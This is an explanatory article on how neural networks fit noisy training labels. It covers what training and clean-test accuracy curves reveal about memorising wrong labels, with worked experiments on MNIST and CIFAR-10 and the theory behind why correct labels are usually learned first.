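# Overfitting and underfitting on noisy labels: what training and test curves reveal about generalisation

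## What do learning curves measure when some labels are wrong?

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. Bulk labelling nearly always produces some. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers a base rate of three cents to label ten small photographs, and about 18% of the individual labels were wrong. A model trained on such data may memorise the mistakes, or it may learn too little of the task. Both lead to bad predictions on new data, and researchers usually tell them apart by plotting the model's accuracy during training. These plots are easy to misread when some labels are wrong, because "accuracy" can mean agreement with the label somebody gave or agreement with the truth.

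### Training a classifier

A classifier is a model that predicts a class, such as the species of a tree. Its accuracy is the fraction of its predictions that are correct. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model with 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 80%. Each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label. The noisy label is the label given in the data, which may differ from the true label. An example is mislabelled if its given label is wrong, and the noise rate, ρ, is the fraction of examples that are mislabelled.

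Most research on the subject uses neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable parameters. For each input, the network outputs a probability for every class and predicts the most probable class. Training changes the parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the given label, averaged over the examples. The loss on a single example is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

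That formula does not include the true class. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", a network that is 99% sure of "dog" incurs a loss of at least 4.6, and training pushes it towards "cat". *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) explains this using the gradient, which sets the direction of each parameter change. The gradient depends on the label only through the difference between the predicted probabilities and the given label, so a wrong label reverses the push that the true class should have received.

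Networks train on small batches of data and update their parameters after each batch. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. With 1,000 examples and batches of 50, an epoch consists of 20 updates.

Developers normally split their labelled data before training; the University of Toronto course *CSC413 Neural Networks and Deep Learning* suggests 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters, and the validation set to make choices that training does not, such as the size of the network or which saved version to keep. They hold back the test set to estimate accuracy on new data. If they use it to choose between models, they will overestimate how well the chosen one performs.

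For diagnosing label noise, the relevant learning curve plots accuracy after each epoch. The term can also mean a plot of accuracy against training set size. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, uses "learning curve" only in this second sense and calls the plot over epochs a "training curve".

### Overfitting, underfitting and the gap

Overfitting means fitting the particular training labels in a way that lowers accuracy on new data. In the Toronto course's example, a model has to recognise Ringo, who happens to wear a red shirt in every training picture. The model learns that red pixels mean Ringo, which works on the training set but not on new pictures. Underfitting means failing to learn the learnable pattern, so accuracy is low on both training and new data.

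When the labels are correct, comparing training and test accuracy is a useful first check. High training accuracy with much lower test accuracy suggests overfitting, and low accuracy on both suggests underfitting. This check is less reliable when some labels are wrong, as the arithmetic below shows.

A model interpolates when it fits every training label, including the wrong ones. In practice, researchers set a threshold, such as the 99.9% agreement with the given labels that Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) use in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. Interpolation depends only on the training labels, so it differs from overfitting, which requires a loss of accuracy on new data, although people often confuse the two.

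### How labels go wrong

In symmetric noise, the simplest kind, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, as when a worker labels pictures without looking at them. With K classes, each true label stays the same with probability 1 − ρ and changes to any particular other class with probability ρ/(K − 1). For ten classes and ρ = 0.4, 60% of dog pictures keep the label "dog" and about 4.4% get each of the nine other labels.

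Under pair-flip noise, all the wrong labels in one class point to the same other class. For example, someone labelling small, grainy pictures might label many trucks "automobile" but none "frog". *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses this noise to model labellers who confuse only very similar classes, and notes that it is much harder to handle than symmetric noise. In its five-class example, pair-flip noise at 45% leaves the true label just 10 percentage points ahead of the wrong one, while symmetric noise at 50% leaves it 37.5 points ahead of each rival. Once more than half the labels in a class flip to the same wrong class, we can't tell from the data alone which label is right, so learning needs some further assumption.

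Real labelling mistakes depend on the example as well as the class, a pattern called instance-dependent noise. A handwritten 4 with a closed top looks like a 9, while a 4 with an open top seldom does. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produce this noise in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* by degrading images and letting a pool of classifiers vote on the result. When they lower the contrast of a dog photograph until little more than a silhouette remains, "cat" becomes a plausible answer. Wei and colleagues found that noise in human labels is also instance-dependent. Their workers labelled CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and confused trucks with automobiles far more often than other pairs.

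In the same experiment, a majority vote among three workers reduced the share of wrong labels on CIFAR-10 to 9%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, a single worker labelled each image and 40.2% of the labels were wrong, so a noise rate of 0.4 is high but realistic.

### The curves that one plot can confuse

A plot with one line for "training accuracy" and another for "test accuracy" hides several distinct quantities once labels are noisy.

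*Noisy training accuracy* is the share of training examples on which the model predicts the given label, whether or not that label is correct. Most training software reports it by default because the given labels are the only ones available. It combines correctly labelled and mislabelled examples, which can behave in opposite ways, so careful experimenters plot the two groups separately.

One curve, the share that the model gets right, is enough for the correctly labelled training examples, but the mislabelled ones need two. Liu and colleagues sorted the predictions on mislabelled examples into three outcomes, and Baygorrea and Gomes turned two of these into formal measures. The memorised fraction, M, is the share of mislabelled training examples for which the model predicts the wrong label that the example was given. The retained fraction, R, is the share for which it still predicts the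 true label. For the rest, the model predicts some third class, so R is guaranteed to equal 1 − M only when there are two classes. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs on handwritten digits with 80% noise, this remaining share reached 0.36 partway through training.

M also has a chance level, because a network that confuses 4 with 9 will match some wrong "9" labels without having memorised them. After one epoch under 40% pair-flip noise, Baygorrea and Gomes measured M at 0.21, but they calculated that 0.19 of this would have arisen whichever examples had been mislabelled. Under symmetric noise of up to 80%, the chance level after one epoch was about 0.02 or less, small enough to ignore for most purposes.

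Computing M and R requires the true labels. Researchers usually have them because they started with a clean dataset and added the errors themselves. A practitioner with a naturally noisy dataset has to pay somebody to relabel a sample.

The relevant measure of performance on unseen data is *clean test accuracy*, the share of test examples for which the model predicts the true label. Researchers often use accuracy on a test set with some wrong labels instead, but even a perfect classifier would score below 100% on such a set.

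### The accuracy identity

A short count connects the training curves. Suppose there are n training examples, of which ρn are mislabelled and (1 − ρ)n are correctly labelled. Let A be the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled ones. It then agrees with the given label on A(1 − ρ)n of these, and on Mρn of the mislabelled ones. Adding the two and dividing by n gives

noisy training accuracy = (1 − ρ) × A + ρ × M

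Baygorrea and Gomes state the same relation in terms of error. The relation is arithmetic and requires no assumptions about the model or the type of noise.

With 1,000 photographs and ρ = 0.4, a classifier that always predicts the true class matches the 600 correct labels but not the 400 wrong ones, so its training accuracy is 60%. A full memoriser reproduces all 1,000 labels and scores 100%, which is 40 points higher even though it is the worse model. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs at this noise rate, training accuracy was 59.1% after five epochs and 98.7% after 200, by which time M was 0.98.

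A model that agrees with no wrong labels can score at most 1 − ρ on the training set. If a model scores higher, M must be at least the excess divided by ρ, because A cannot exceed 1. The usual gap between training and test accuracy can therefore mislead. Suppose that training accuracy and clean test accuracy are both 80%. With clean training labels, the zero gap would look healthy. At ρ = 0.4, however, a training accuracy of 80% means that the model agrees with at least half of the wrong labels. A perfect classifier would score 60% on the training labels and 100% on clean test labels, so its test accuracy would be 40 points higher than its training accuracy.

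A score at the ceiling is less informative, because 60% can come from perfect learning (A = 1, M = 0) or from a mediocre model that has learned some of the wrong labels (A = 0.8, M = 0.3). Only clean test accuracy, or accuracy measured separately on the two groups of training examples, distinguishes them.

The identity also needs the right ρ, which not all papers define the same way. If each label has a probability p of being redrawn at random from all C classes, some redrawn labels will still be correct. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) therefore gives the true noise rate as (C − 1)p/C. With ten classes and p = 0.4, the noise rate is 36% and the ceiling is 64%. Anyone who took ρ to be 0.4 and saw a score of 64% would conclude that the model had memorised at least a tenth of the wrong labels, when it might have memorised none.

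Test sets have ceilings for the same reason. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. The rate varies widely between datasets. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counts 11.1% wrong labels in the validation set of ImageNet, a large photograph collection that developers routinely use to compare models, and 0.8% in the CIFAR-10 test set. These errors matter more when a model is close to the ceiling. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished talking, has test labels that are an estimated 97.1% accurate, based on one listener's check of 197 clips. A score much above that would mean agreement with the labellers' mistakes, but the best model reached only 86.13%, so label errors were not what limited its score.

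### A provisional table of patterns

In the best-known pattern, the training curve climbs past the ceiling while clean test accuracy rises and then drops. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports this pattern for an image network trained on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. The network's agreement with the given labels approached 100% at every noise level, and its clean test accuracy was lower with heavier noise.

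The table is provisional because other tasks behave differently. *NoiseBench* (2024) trained models to pick out names in text and scored them against both the noisy and the clean versions of their training labels. The clean score was higher during the early epochs when the errors were simulated, but it was never higher when the errors were real, because the models began fitting the wrong labels at once. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks trained on arithmetic problems with some wrong answers memorised the wrong labels faster than the correct ones. Their test accuracy improved substantially only long after training accuracy had reached 100%, so their early epochs would have wrongly suggested that they could only overfit.

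The figures in the table assume a noise rate of 0.4 and therefore a ceiling of 60%.

| Accuracy on the given training labels | Clean test accuracy | First diagnosis (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off near 60% | High and steady | The model has learned the task and memorised few wrong labels |
| Climbs past 60% towards 100% | Rises, then falls | Overfitting to wrong labels |
| Stays well below 60% | Low | Underfitting |
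| Swings from epoch to epoch | Swings as well | Unstable fitting: predictions keep changing without settling |
| Reaches about 100% | Stays high | Interpolation with little harm |
| Reaches about 100% early | Low for a long time, then rises | Late generalisation; too early to judge at the first plateau |

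## How do the curves show that a model is memorising wrong labels?

Neural networks can reach 100% accuracy on their training labels even when the labels have nothing to do with the inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random class and trained several standard networks without changing their usual settings. One of them, a small version of the image network Inception, fitted all 50,000 random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The same network also reached 100% training accuracy with the true labels, but scored 85.75% on the test set. Final training accuracy therefore didn't show whether the network had learned the task.

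Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted every version of the training set perfectly, and their final test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on data with between 20% and 80% of the labels randomised. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and fit individual exceptions later.

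### A worked case: handwritten digits with 40% wrong labels

Baygorrea and Gomes recorded this sequence epoch by epoch. They used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. It takes in 784 pixel values, passes them through two layers of 512 units and outputs ten probabilities. It has 669,706 parameters, about eleven for each training image.

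They trained it for 200 epochs on the cross-entropy loss, in batches of 256 images, using Adam, a common rule for setting the size of each parameter update. They didn't use dropout or weight decay, two common techniques for limiting overfitting. The noise was symmetric, and they did ten runs at each noise rate, each with different starting parameters and a different draw of wrong labels. After every epoch, they measured accuracy on all the training and test images.

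At ρ = 0.4, about 24,000 training images had a wrong label. After five epochs, noisy training accuracy was 59.1%, just below the 60% ceiling. Most of the predictions counted as errors were true digits scored against wrong labels. The retained fraction, R, was 95.7%, so the network predicted the true digit for roughly 23,000 of the 24,000 mislabelled images, even though it had trained on each wrong label five times. The memorised fraction, M, was at most 3%, so by the accuracy identity, accuracy on the correctly labelled images was between 96.5% and 98.5%.

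Clean test accuracy peaked at 96.5% at about the same time. The network was therefore almost as accurate on the mislabelled training images as on the test images, which suggests that the wrong labels had barely reduced its accuracy by then.

M passed 10% at epoch 12, 50% at epoch 20 and 90% at about epoch 45. By epoch 200, M was 98.0% and noisy training accuracy was 98.7%. Clean test accuracy had fallen to 65.9%, 30.6 points below its peak. The standard deviation across the ten runs was 0.2 points at the peak and 1.1 at the end, so random variation between runs cannot explain the fall.

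Long training cannot explain it either, because with correct labels the same network's test accuracy was 98.6% at its best and still 98.5% after 200 epochs. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) made a similar comparison on artificial data, which made it possible to measure separately how far a network had learned the shared signal and how far it had memorised the random details of single examples. With wrong labels, memorisation gradually overtook signal learning, particularly on the mislabelled examples. In a nearly identical run without wrong labels, signal learning stayed ahead throughout.

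### The same experiment at other noise rates

The table gives Baygorrea and Gomes's averages over ten runs.

| Noise rate | Best clean test accuracy | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when M reaches 10% | Epoch when M reaches 50% | Final clean test accuracy | Final M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109.1 | – | – | 98.5% | – |
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 65.9% | 98.0% |
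| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 20.0% | 96.2% |
| 100% | – | – | – | 20.6 | 0.5% | 96.2% |

Even with 80% noise, the network reached 86.3% accuracy on the test set. The true digit was still by far the most common label in each class, at 20% compared with 8.9% for each of the nine wrong digits. The final accuracies were much lower, close to the share of correct labels in the training set. Copying the label of one similar training image for each test image would give about the same result.

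The 0.5% test accuracy in the last row is far below the 10% that guessing would give. When every label is wrong, a "7" on an image means that the digit is not a 7, so the network learned to avoid the true digit. Baygorrea and Gomes also ran a version closer to Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which they redrew every label at random from all ten digits, so that about a tenth were correct by chance. Test accuracy in that version was 10.1%.

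For noise rates from 20% to 80%, test accuracy peaked five to eight epochs before M reached 10%. Memorisation could already be lowering test accuracy before M reaches 10%, because at ρ = 0.4 the network has to fit about 2,400 wrong labels to reach that level.

### What two curves show and what the split adds

Most practitioners plot only accuracy on the noisy training labels and test accuracy. If the test labels are clean, these two curves are enough to reveal overfitting, because training accuracy rises while test accuracy falls. If the noise rate is also known, the accuracy identity gives a minimum for M. In the worked case, this minimum is 96.8% at epoch 200 and the measured value was 98.0%, so by then separate curves for the correctly labelled and mislabelled examples add very little.

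They add much more at epoch 5, when the network disagreed with 40.9% of the training labels. An ordinary training curve would count all these disagreements as errors, but since R was 95.7%, about 94% of them were correct predictions on mislabelled images. Someone may suspect this from the two usual curves, but cannot use them to tell which disagreements are corrections and which are mistakes.

Separate training curves for correctly labelled and mislabelled images are also useful in the middle of training, especially when nobody knows the noise rate. A rise in overall training accuracy from 60% to 80% could mean that the network is learning difficult but correctly labelled images, or that it is memorising wrong labels. Falling test accuracy makes memorisation of wrong labels more likely, but a network can also overfit to quirks of correctly labelled examples. The separate curves show how much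 of the rise comes from each group. Between epochs 5 and 200, training accuracy rose by 39.6 points, and at least 38 of those came from mislabelled images.

Plotting R and M separately also helps to show when memorisation starts. In the runs with 80% noise, the share of mislabelled images for which the network predicted a digit that was neither the true one nor the assigned label peaked at around epoch 16 and had fallen to 3% by epoch 200. Counting an image as memorised as soon as the network stopped predicting its true digit would therefore have put the start of memorisation too early.

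Liu and colleagues plotted the same split for ResNet-34, a much deeper image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network also first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled photographs, then memorised their wrong labels. So the pattern also occurs beyond handwritten digits and simple networks.

### When a match is not memorisation

Baygorrea and Gomes calculate the chance level of M, which is the share of wrong labels that the network would match by accident. For each mislabelled image, they take all the training images of the same true class and find the share for which the network predicts that wrong label. They then average these shares across the mislabelled images. For example, if a 4 is labelled "5" and the network predicts "5" for 3% of all 4s in the training set, that image contributes 0.03 to the average.

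The type of noise strongly affects how many wrong labels a network matches by accident. Suppose the network misclassifies a share *e* of the images in a class. Symmetric noise with ten classes spreads the wrong labels evenly over nine alternatives, so the network would match about *e*/9 of that class's wrong labels by chance. With an error rate of 9%, that is only 1%.

In the pair-flip runs, every wrong label was the next digit up, with 9 becoming 0. The chance level for the 4s is therefore the share of 4s for which the network predicts "5", with no division by nine. The noise also makes this mistake more likely. At ρ = 0.4, 60% of the 4s have the label "4" and 40% have the label "5", so a network trained for one epoch predicts "5" for many 4s, whether or not they are mislabelled. The chance level after one epoch was below 0.01 for pair-flip rates of 10% and 20%, but 0.036 at 30% and 0.194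 at 40%.

This can badly distort the apparent start of memorisation. At 40% pair-flip noise, M passed 10% after only 1.8 epochs. Baygorrea and Gomes correct for chance with

κ = (M − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

which is 0 when M equals its chance level and 1 when the network has memorised every wrong label. The corrected measure passed 10% after 6.9 epochs. Under symmetric noise at the same rate, both measures passed 10% at epoch 12.0, so the dates in the worked case need no correction.

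### How far the digit experiment generalises

Baygorrea and Gomes used one small architecture, two small datasets and only synthetic noise. In 280 further runs, they varied the optimiser, training schedule and type of noise, and added Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Test accuracy still fell. On average across symmetric noise rates from 20% to 80%, the final network's test accuracy was 40.3 points below its best on MNIST and 35.7 points below on Fashion-MNIST. When they replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler update rule, accuracy on MNIST fell by 39.8 points.

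The optimiser affected whether the networks fitted every training label. With stochastic gradient descent, every run did, and the runs with noisy labels typically took between 113 and 122 epochs. With Adam at a constant learning rate, no noisy run did so within 200 epochs. A training curve that levels off a little below 100% is therefore not evidence that the network is resistant to the remaining wrong labels.

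A different way of training can reverse the early part of the sequence. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* trained a three-layer network on MNIST using the full training set for each update instead of small batches, and early in training the network fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones. This seriously limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the worked case, which uses the same images. It isn't safe to assume a high R in the first few epochs of a new setting without measuring it.

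### Human labelling errors

The symmetric noise in the worked case is also unlike most human error. Wei and colleagues found that the mistakes in their human labels for CIFAR-10 were best described as a mixture of symmetric noise and confusion between similar classes. Workers swapped trucks and automobiles, for example, at a rate of roughly 25% to 30%. The researchers collected three labels for each image and built a deliberately bad set by choosing a wrong label whenever at least one worker had given one. This set has a noise rate of 40.21%, which is close to that of the worked case but more than twice that of a typical single worker's labels.

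*Fisher Rank Inflation* used this set to train ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-34, on 20,000 images. It tracked memorisation indirectly, through the effective rank of the gradients that individual examples produce in the network's last layer. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions the gradients spread over. It is low while the network learns patterns that many examples share, rises as the network fits individual wrong labels, and falls again once it has fitted them.

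Over five runs, the effective rank began to rise an average of 29 epochs before test accuracy clearly dropped (standard deviation 13 epochs). Wrong labels appear to have driven the rise. Of the 100 images that contributed most to the effective rank at its peak, 94.4% were mislabelled, compared with 39.7% of all the images examined. The paper also used symmetric noise to test whether difficult images could produce a similar result. Correctly labelled images with a high loss contributed almost nothing, while memorised wrong labels contributed a great deal.

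This order of events seems to contradict the digit experiment, in which test accuracy peaked before M had risen much, but which event comes first depends partly on how each study dates them. Baygorrea and Gomes date the decline from the highest point of the test curve, while *Fisher Rank Inflation* dates it from a noticeable drop, which comes later. *Fisher Rank Inflation* also dates the rise in rank from the point at which 20% of the eventual increase has occurred, which nobody can know until the run is over.

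Human errors may do less damage than the digit results suggest. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) argues that real errors tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, so a network can fit them by moving that boundary slightly. Fitting a clear picture of a ship labelled "frog" would distort the boundary far more. This evidence is indirect, because the paper offers the argument to explain why methods of handling label noise gained less accuracy on real datasets than on synthetic ones.

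Memorisation is also harder to define for human errors. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) used a stricter test, which compares networks trained with a given example to networks trained without it. If both predict the example's wrong label, they must have learned the mistake from other examples. This happened with more of the human errors on CIFAR-10 than of the synthetic errors used for comparison. M would count all such errors as memorised. The chance correction would remove only some of them, because it uses the average confusion rate for a whole class, while people and networks may misclassify the same ambiguous pictures. On human labels, M can therefore be high partly because the network makes the same mistakes as the labellers.

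## Why are correct labels usually learned first, and when are they not?

Nothing in the training data marks the wrong labels, so if a network learns the correct ones first, the reason must be how training combines the examples. Each update follows the average of the gradients from the examples in a batch. In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) proposed that this averaging causes the network to learn correct labels first. A parameter change that helps many examples appears in many of their gradients and adds up in the average, while a change that helps only one example contributes very little.

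Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, show the effect with a linear model and four training examples. Each example has one feature of its own and one that all four share, and either is enough to predict the label. In the average gradient, the component for the shared feature is four times as large as that for any individual feature. The weight on the shared feature therefore grows fastest, and the model does well on a fifth example it hasn't trained on.

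### A count with 100 photographs

Suppose a training set with ten classes includes 100 photographs of dogs. Seventy are labelled "dog", and the other 30 are wrongly labelled, with three or four in each of the nine other classes. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 0.1. Under the cross-entropy loss, each photograph pushes the score of its labelled class up by 1 minus that class's predicted probability, and pushes the score of every other class down by that class's predicted probability.

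On the features that all 100 photographs share, the pushes on "dog" total 70 × 0.9 − 30 × 0.1 = 60. The pushes on "cat", which has about 3.3 of the labels, total 3.3 × 0.9 − 96.7 × 0.1 = −6.7, and the total is the same for each of the other eight wrong classes. The network therefore learns to predict "dog" from the shared features, even for the 30 mislabelled photographs. If all 30 wrong labels had been "cat", the total for "cat" would also have been positive, at +20.

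Each mislabelled photograph also has details of its own, such as a particular patch of grass. Only that photograph's label pushes on the weights that respond to those details alone, with a strength of 0.9. This is far smaller than the push of 60, but the larger push falls to zero once the network gives these photographs a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.033 for each other class. At that point, each correctly labelled photograph still pushes towards its label with a strength of 0.3, and each mislabelled one with 0.97. The 30 wrong labels now push harder in total than the 70 correct ones (29 against 21), and the network can fit them only by memorising individual details.

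Real dogs don't all share one feature, so real networks follow this count only loosely.

### Tests of the gradient account

Chatterjee looked for the same shift from correct to wrong labels on MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer and batches of 100 images. After shuffling 25%, 50% or 75% of the labels, Chatterjee estimated how much of the fall in the loss came from correctly labelled and mislabelled images. At 25% and 50%, correctly labelled images accounted for more of the fall at first, but mislabelled images overtook them after a few steps. This change in order disappeared when Chatterjee randomly reassigned which images counted as mislabelled. At 75%, there were so many mislabelled images that they accounted for more of the fall from the start, although the network still learned the correct labels faster.

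An experiment by Chatterjee and Zielinski suggests that networks learn some images early because of what those images have in common, rather than because each is easier to fit on its own. They took ImageNet photographs that a standard network reliably learned early or late, and trained a network on one photograph at a time. The early photographs took about as many steps as the late ones, and were faster to learn only in large groups.

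In the same paper, the researchers also replaced half of the ImageNet images with random noise, then trained one network on the average of three small batches' gradients and another on their median, which suppresses any change that comes from only one of the three batches. The network trained on the average fitted everything, while the one trained on the median learned the real images but not the noise. This is the most direct evidence that averaging lets networks memorise, because the researchers changed nothing else, though they corrupted images and not labels. In a separate run, they randomised half of the ImageNet labels and found that the gradients of correctly labelled images agreed more closely and that the network learned those images much faster.

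In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied human labelling errors using a deliberately bad set of CIFAR-10 labels, 40.21% of which are wrong. For a sample of images, they measured how strongly each epoch's updates raised the probability of each class. Early in training, the probability of the true class rose fastest even on mislabelled images, and the given class overtook it only later. Human errors are spread less evenly across the wrong classes than symmetric noise, but in this dataset they were spread evenly enough for the model to learn the correct labels first.

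Networks usually learn correctly labelled images first as a group, but they learn some of them late. Pan and colleagues also found correctly labelled images of dogs whose loss stayed as high as that of mislabelled images over the first 30 epochs. An image that the network learns late may therefore be correctly labelled but unusual.

### A proof for a simple classifier

Liu and colleagues proved that a similar sequence occurs in softmax regression, a classifier with no hidden layers. It computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features and turns the scores into probabilities. Their data form two clouds of points in p dimensions, centred at +v and −v, where v is a vector of length 1. The points scatter around each centre with a small standard deviation σ in every dimension. Only a point's position along v helps predict its true class.

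Each label has a probability Δ of being redrawn at random, so with two classes the noise rate is Δ/2. The theorem requires the number of examples, n, to be large and the number of dimensions, p, to be between (1 − Δ/2)n and n. For 10,000 examples with 20% wrong labels, that means between 8,000 and 10,000 dimensions. The proof has three steps.

1. **Early updates point towards the true direction.** At the start, the classifier gives both classes a probability of about 0.5 for every example, so all examples have about the same influence. Most labels are correct, so the average update points partly along v. The cosine of the angle between them is at least 1/6, whereas a random direction in so many dimensions would have a cosine near zero. By the end of this stage, the classifier predicts the true class for more than 99.99% of the mislabelled examples, up from about half.

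2. **The gradients of correctly labelled examples shrink.** Suppose that the classifier now gives the true class a probability of 0.95. A correctly labelled example pushes with a strength of only 0.05, and a mislabelled one with 0.95. At a noise rate of 20%, the wrong labels then push almost five times as hard in total (0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 against 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04). The theorem guarantees a smaller shift than in this illustration, but in the same direction.

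3. **The classifier memorises the wrong labels.** It cannot fit them along v, where the correct labels contradict them, but the thousands of other dimensions contain random details of single examples. When p/n is above 1 − Δ/2, there are enough dimensions for a flat boundary to separate the given labels perfectly, wrong ones included. Gradient descent on this loss eventually finds such a boundary whenever one exists.

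The theorem covers accuracy on the training examples, but not how much accuracy on new data suffers. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* addresses both in a proof for a two-layer convolutional network, a type of network common in image recognition. At the end of the first stage, the network predicts the true class for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. As the loss approaches zero, it memorises a fixed share of the wrong labels, and its test error is then at least half the rate at which labels flip (or half the lower rate, if the two classes differ). However, the test examples in this proof reuse random details from the training examples, so the memorised details mislead the network directly. The harm could be smaller if the test examples had new random details.

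The paper also describes training VGG, a deeper image network, on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and automobiles with 20% of the labels flipped. The network's agreement with the wrong labels first fell and then climbed to 100%, as the theory predicts.

### Using early predictions to prevent memorisation

Liu and colleagues designed a loss that counters the last two steps. It adds a term to the cross-entropy:

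loss = cross-entropy + (λ/n) × Σ log(1 − p·t)

Here p is the list of probabilities the network currently gives for an example, and t is a running average of the probabilities it gave earlier. The product p·t multiplies the two lists class by class and sums the results, so it is large when both give a high probability to the same class. The added term is lower when p·t is larger, and λ sets the term's weight.

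Suppose a dog is labelled "cat" in a two-class problem, and both the current prediction and the running average give "dog" a probability of 0.9. The cross-entropy pushes the score for "dog" down with strength 0.9, and the added term pushes it up with strength 0.4λ. At λ = 2.25 the two cancel, so the wrong label has no effect. On correctly labelled examples, the added term keeps pushing towards the true class after the cross-entropy has almost stopped, so these examples continue to influence training.

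In 2020, Liu and colleagues found that this method gave the best results among those they compared that changed only the loss. With a nominal 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it gave ResNet-34 a test accuracy of 89.15%, compared with 81.88% for ordinary cross-entropy and 87.13% for the best rival loss. At 80% noise, it reached 73.86%, compared with 53.82% for cross-entropy.

The method depends on early predictions that are mostly right. If a network fits wrong labels first, the running average will contain those labels, and the added term will help preserve them.

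### Arithmetic, where wrong labels came first

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* found such a reversal in modular arithmetic. The main task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total exceeds 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 such sums, and the researchers trained networks on half of them. They replaced up to about 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones.

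The networks had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units. They received the two numbers as unrelated symbols, so 5 was no more similar to 6 than to 80. Each update used the whole training set, and most runs lasted 200,000 epochs. The researchers mainly used the optimisers Adam, AdamW (a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately) and the newer Muon.

With all three, accuracy on the wrong labels rose earlier than accuracy on the correct ones, in both small and large networks. The difference in speed was modest, but larger at lower noise rates. Stochastic gradient descent gave the same order, although it learned the task very slowly. Chance matches cannot explain the result, because there were 113 possible answers, so a network that had memorised nothing would match fewer than 1% of the wrong labels. The networks learned the correct rule internally, but much later.

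The researchers explain the order by measuring how much each update helps an average example of each kind. Let G₁ be the summed gradient of the N₁ correctly labelled examples, and G₂ that of the N₂ mislabelled ones. For a small step, the progress per example is proportional to

correct labels: (G₁·G₁ + G₁·G₂) / N₁

wrong labels: (G₂·G₂ + G₁·G₂) / N₂

At the start of training, G₁·G₂ was negative, which means the two groups pushed partly against each other. Both kinds of example still made progress, and the researchers argue that the mislabelled examples made more progress each because their progress was divided among fewer examples.

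That explanation is incomplete, because conflict between the groups also occurs in networks that learn correct labels first, as *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) notes from earlier work. Being the smaller group doesn't help the mislabelled examples either, because the conflict term is the same in both formulas and dividing it by a smaller number increases its negative effect on each of them. The wrong labels can be learned faster only if the gradients of the correctly labelled examples reinforce each other unusually weakly.

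Modular addition makes this likely. Two correct sums that share one number, such as 5 + 20 and 5 + 31, always have different answers, so training on them pushes the weights for "5" in conflicting directions. Random answers occasionally match. The more correct sums each number has, the more they conflict, which would also explain why the gap was larger at lower noise rates. The correct answers show a common pattern only once the network combines both numbers.

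At face value, the paper's full-batch run on MNIST casts doubt on whether correct labels were learned first in Baygorrea and Gomes's digit experiment. After one epoch with AdamW, a single update in this run, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones at 5% noise. At 20% noise, it matched 10.75% of the wrong labels and 2.89% of the correct ones.

These figures don't show memorisation. Under symmetric noise, a model with an error rate of 97.14% would match about 97.14/9 = 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance, almost exactly what the researchers measured. After the second epoch at 5% noise, accuracy was 46.29% on the correct labels and had dropped to 6.47% on the wrong ones, close to the chance level of 6.0%. The MNIST run is therefore weak evidence of a reversal and gives little reason to doubt the digit experiment.

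### What "correct first" depends on

The correct labels need a common pattern that is easy to find and strong enough to outweigh the details of individual examples. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* expresses this strength as a ratio:

n × (length of the signal)² / (σ² × number of dimensions)

The numerator reflects how fast the network learns the shared signal from all n examples together, and the denominator reflects how fast it learns the random details of a single example. In the paper's simulation the ratio was 20, and the network learned the signal first. In Liu and colleagues' theorem the ratio is above 1/σ², which is large because σ is small.

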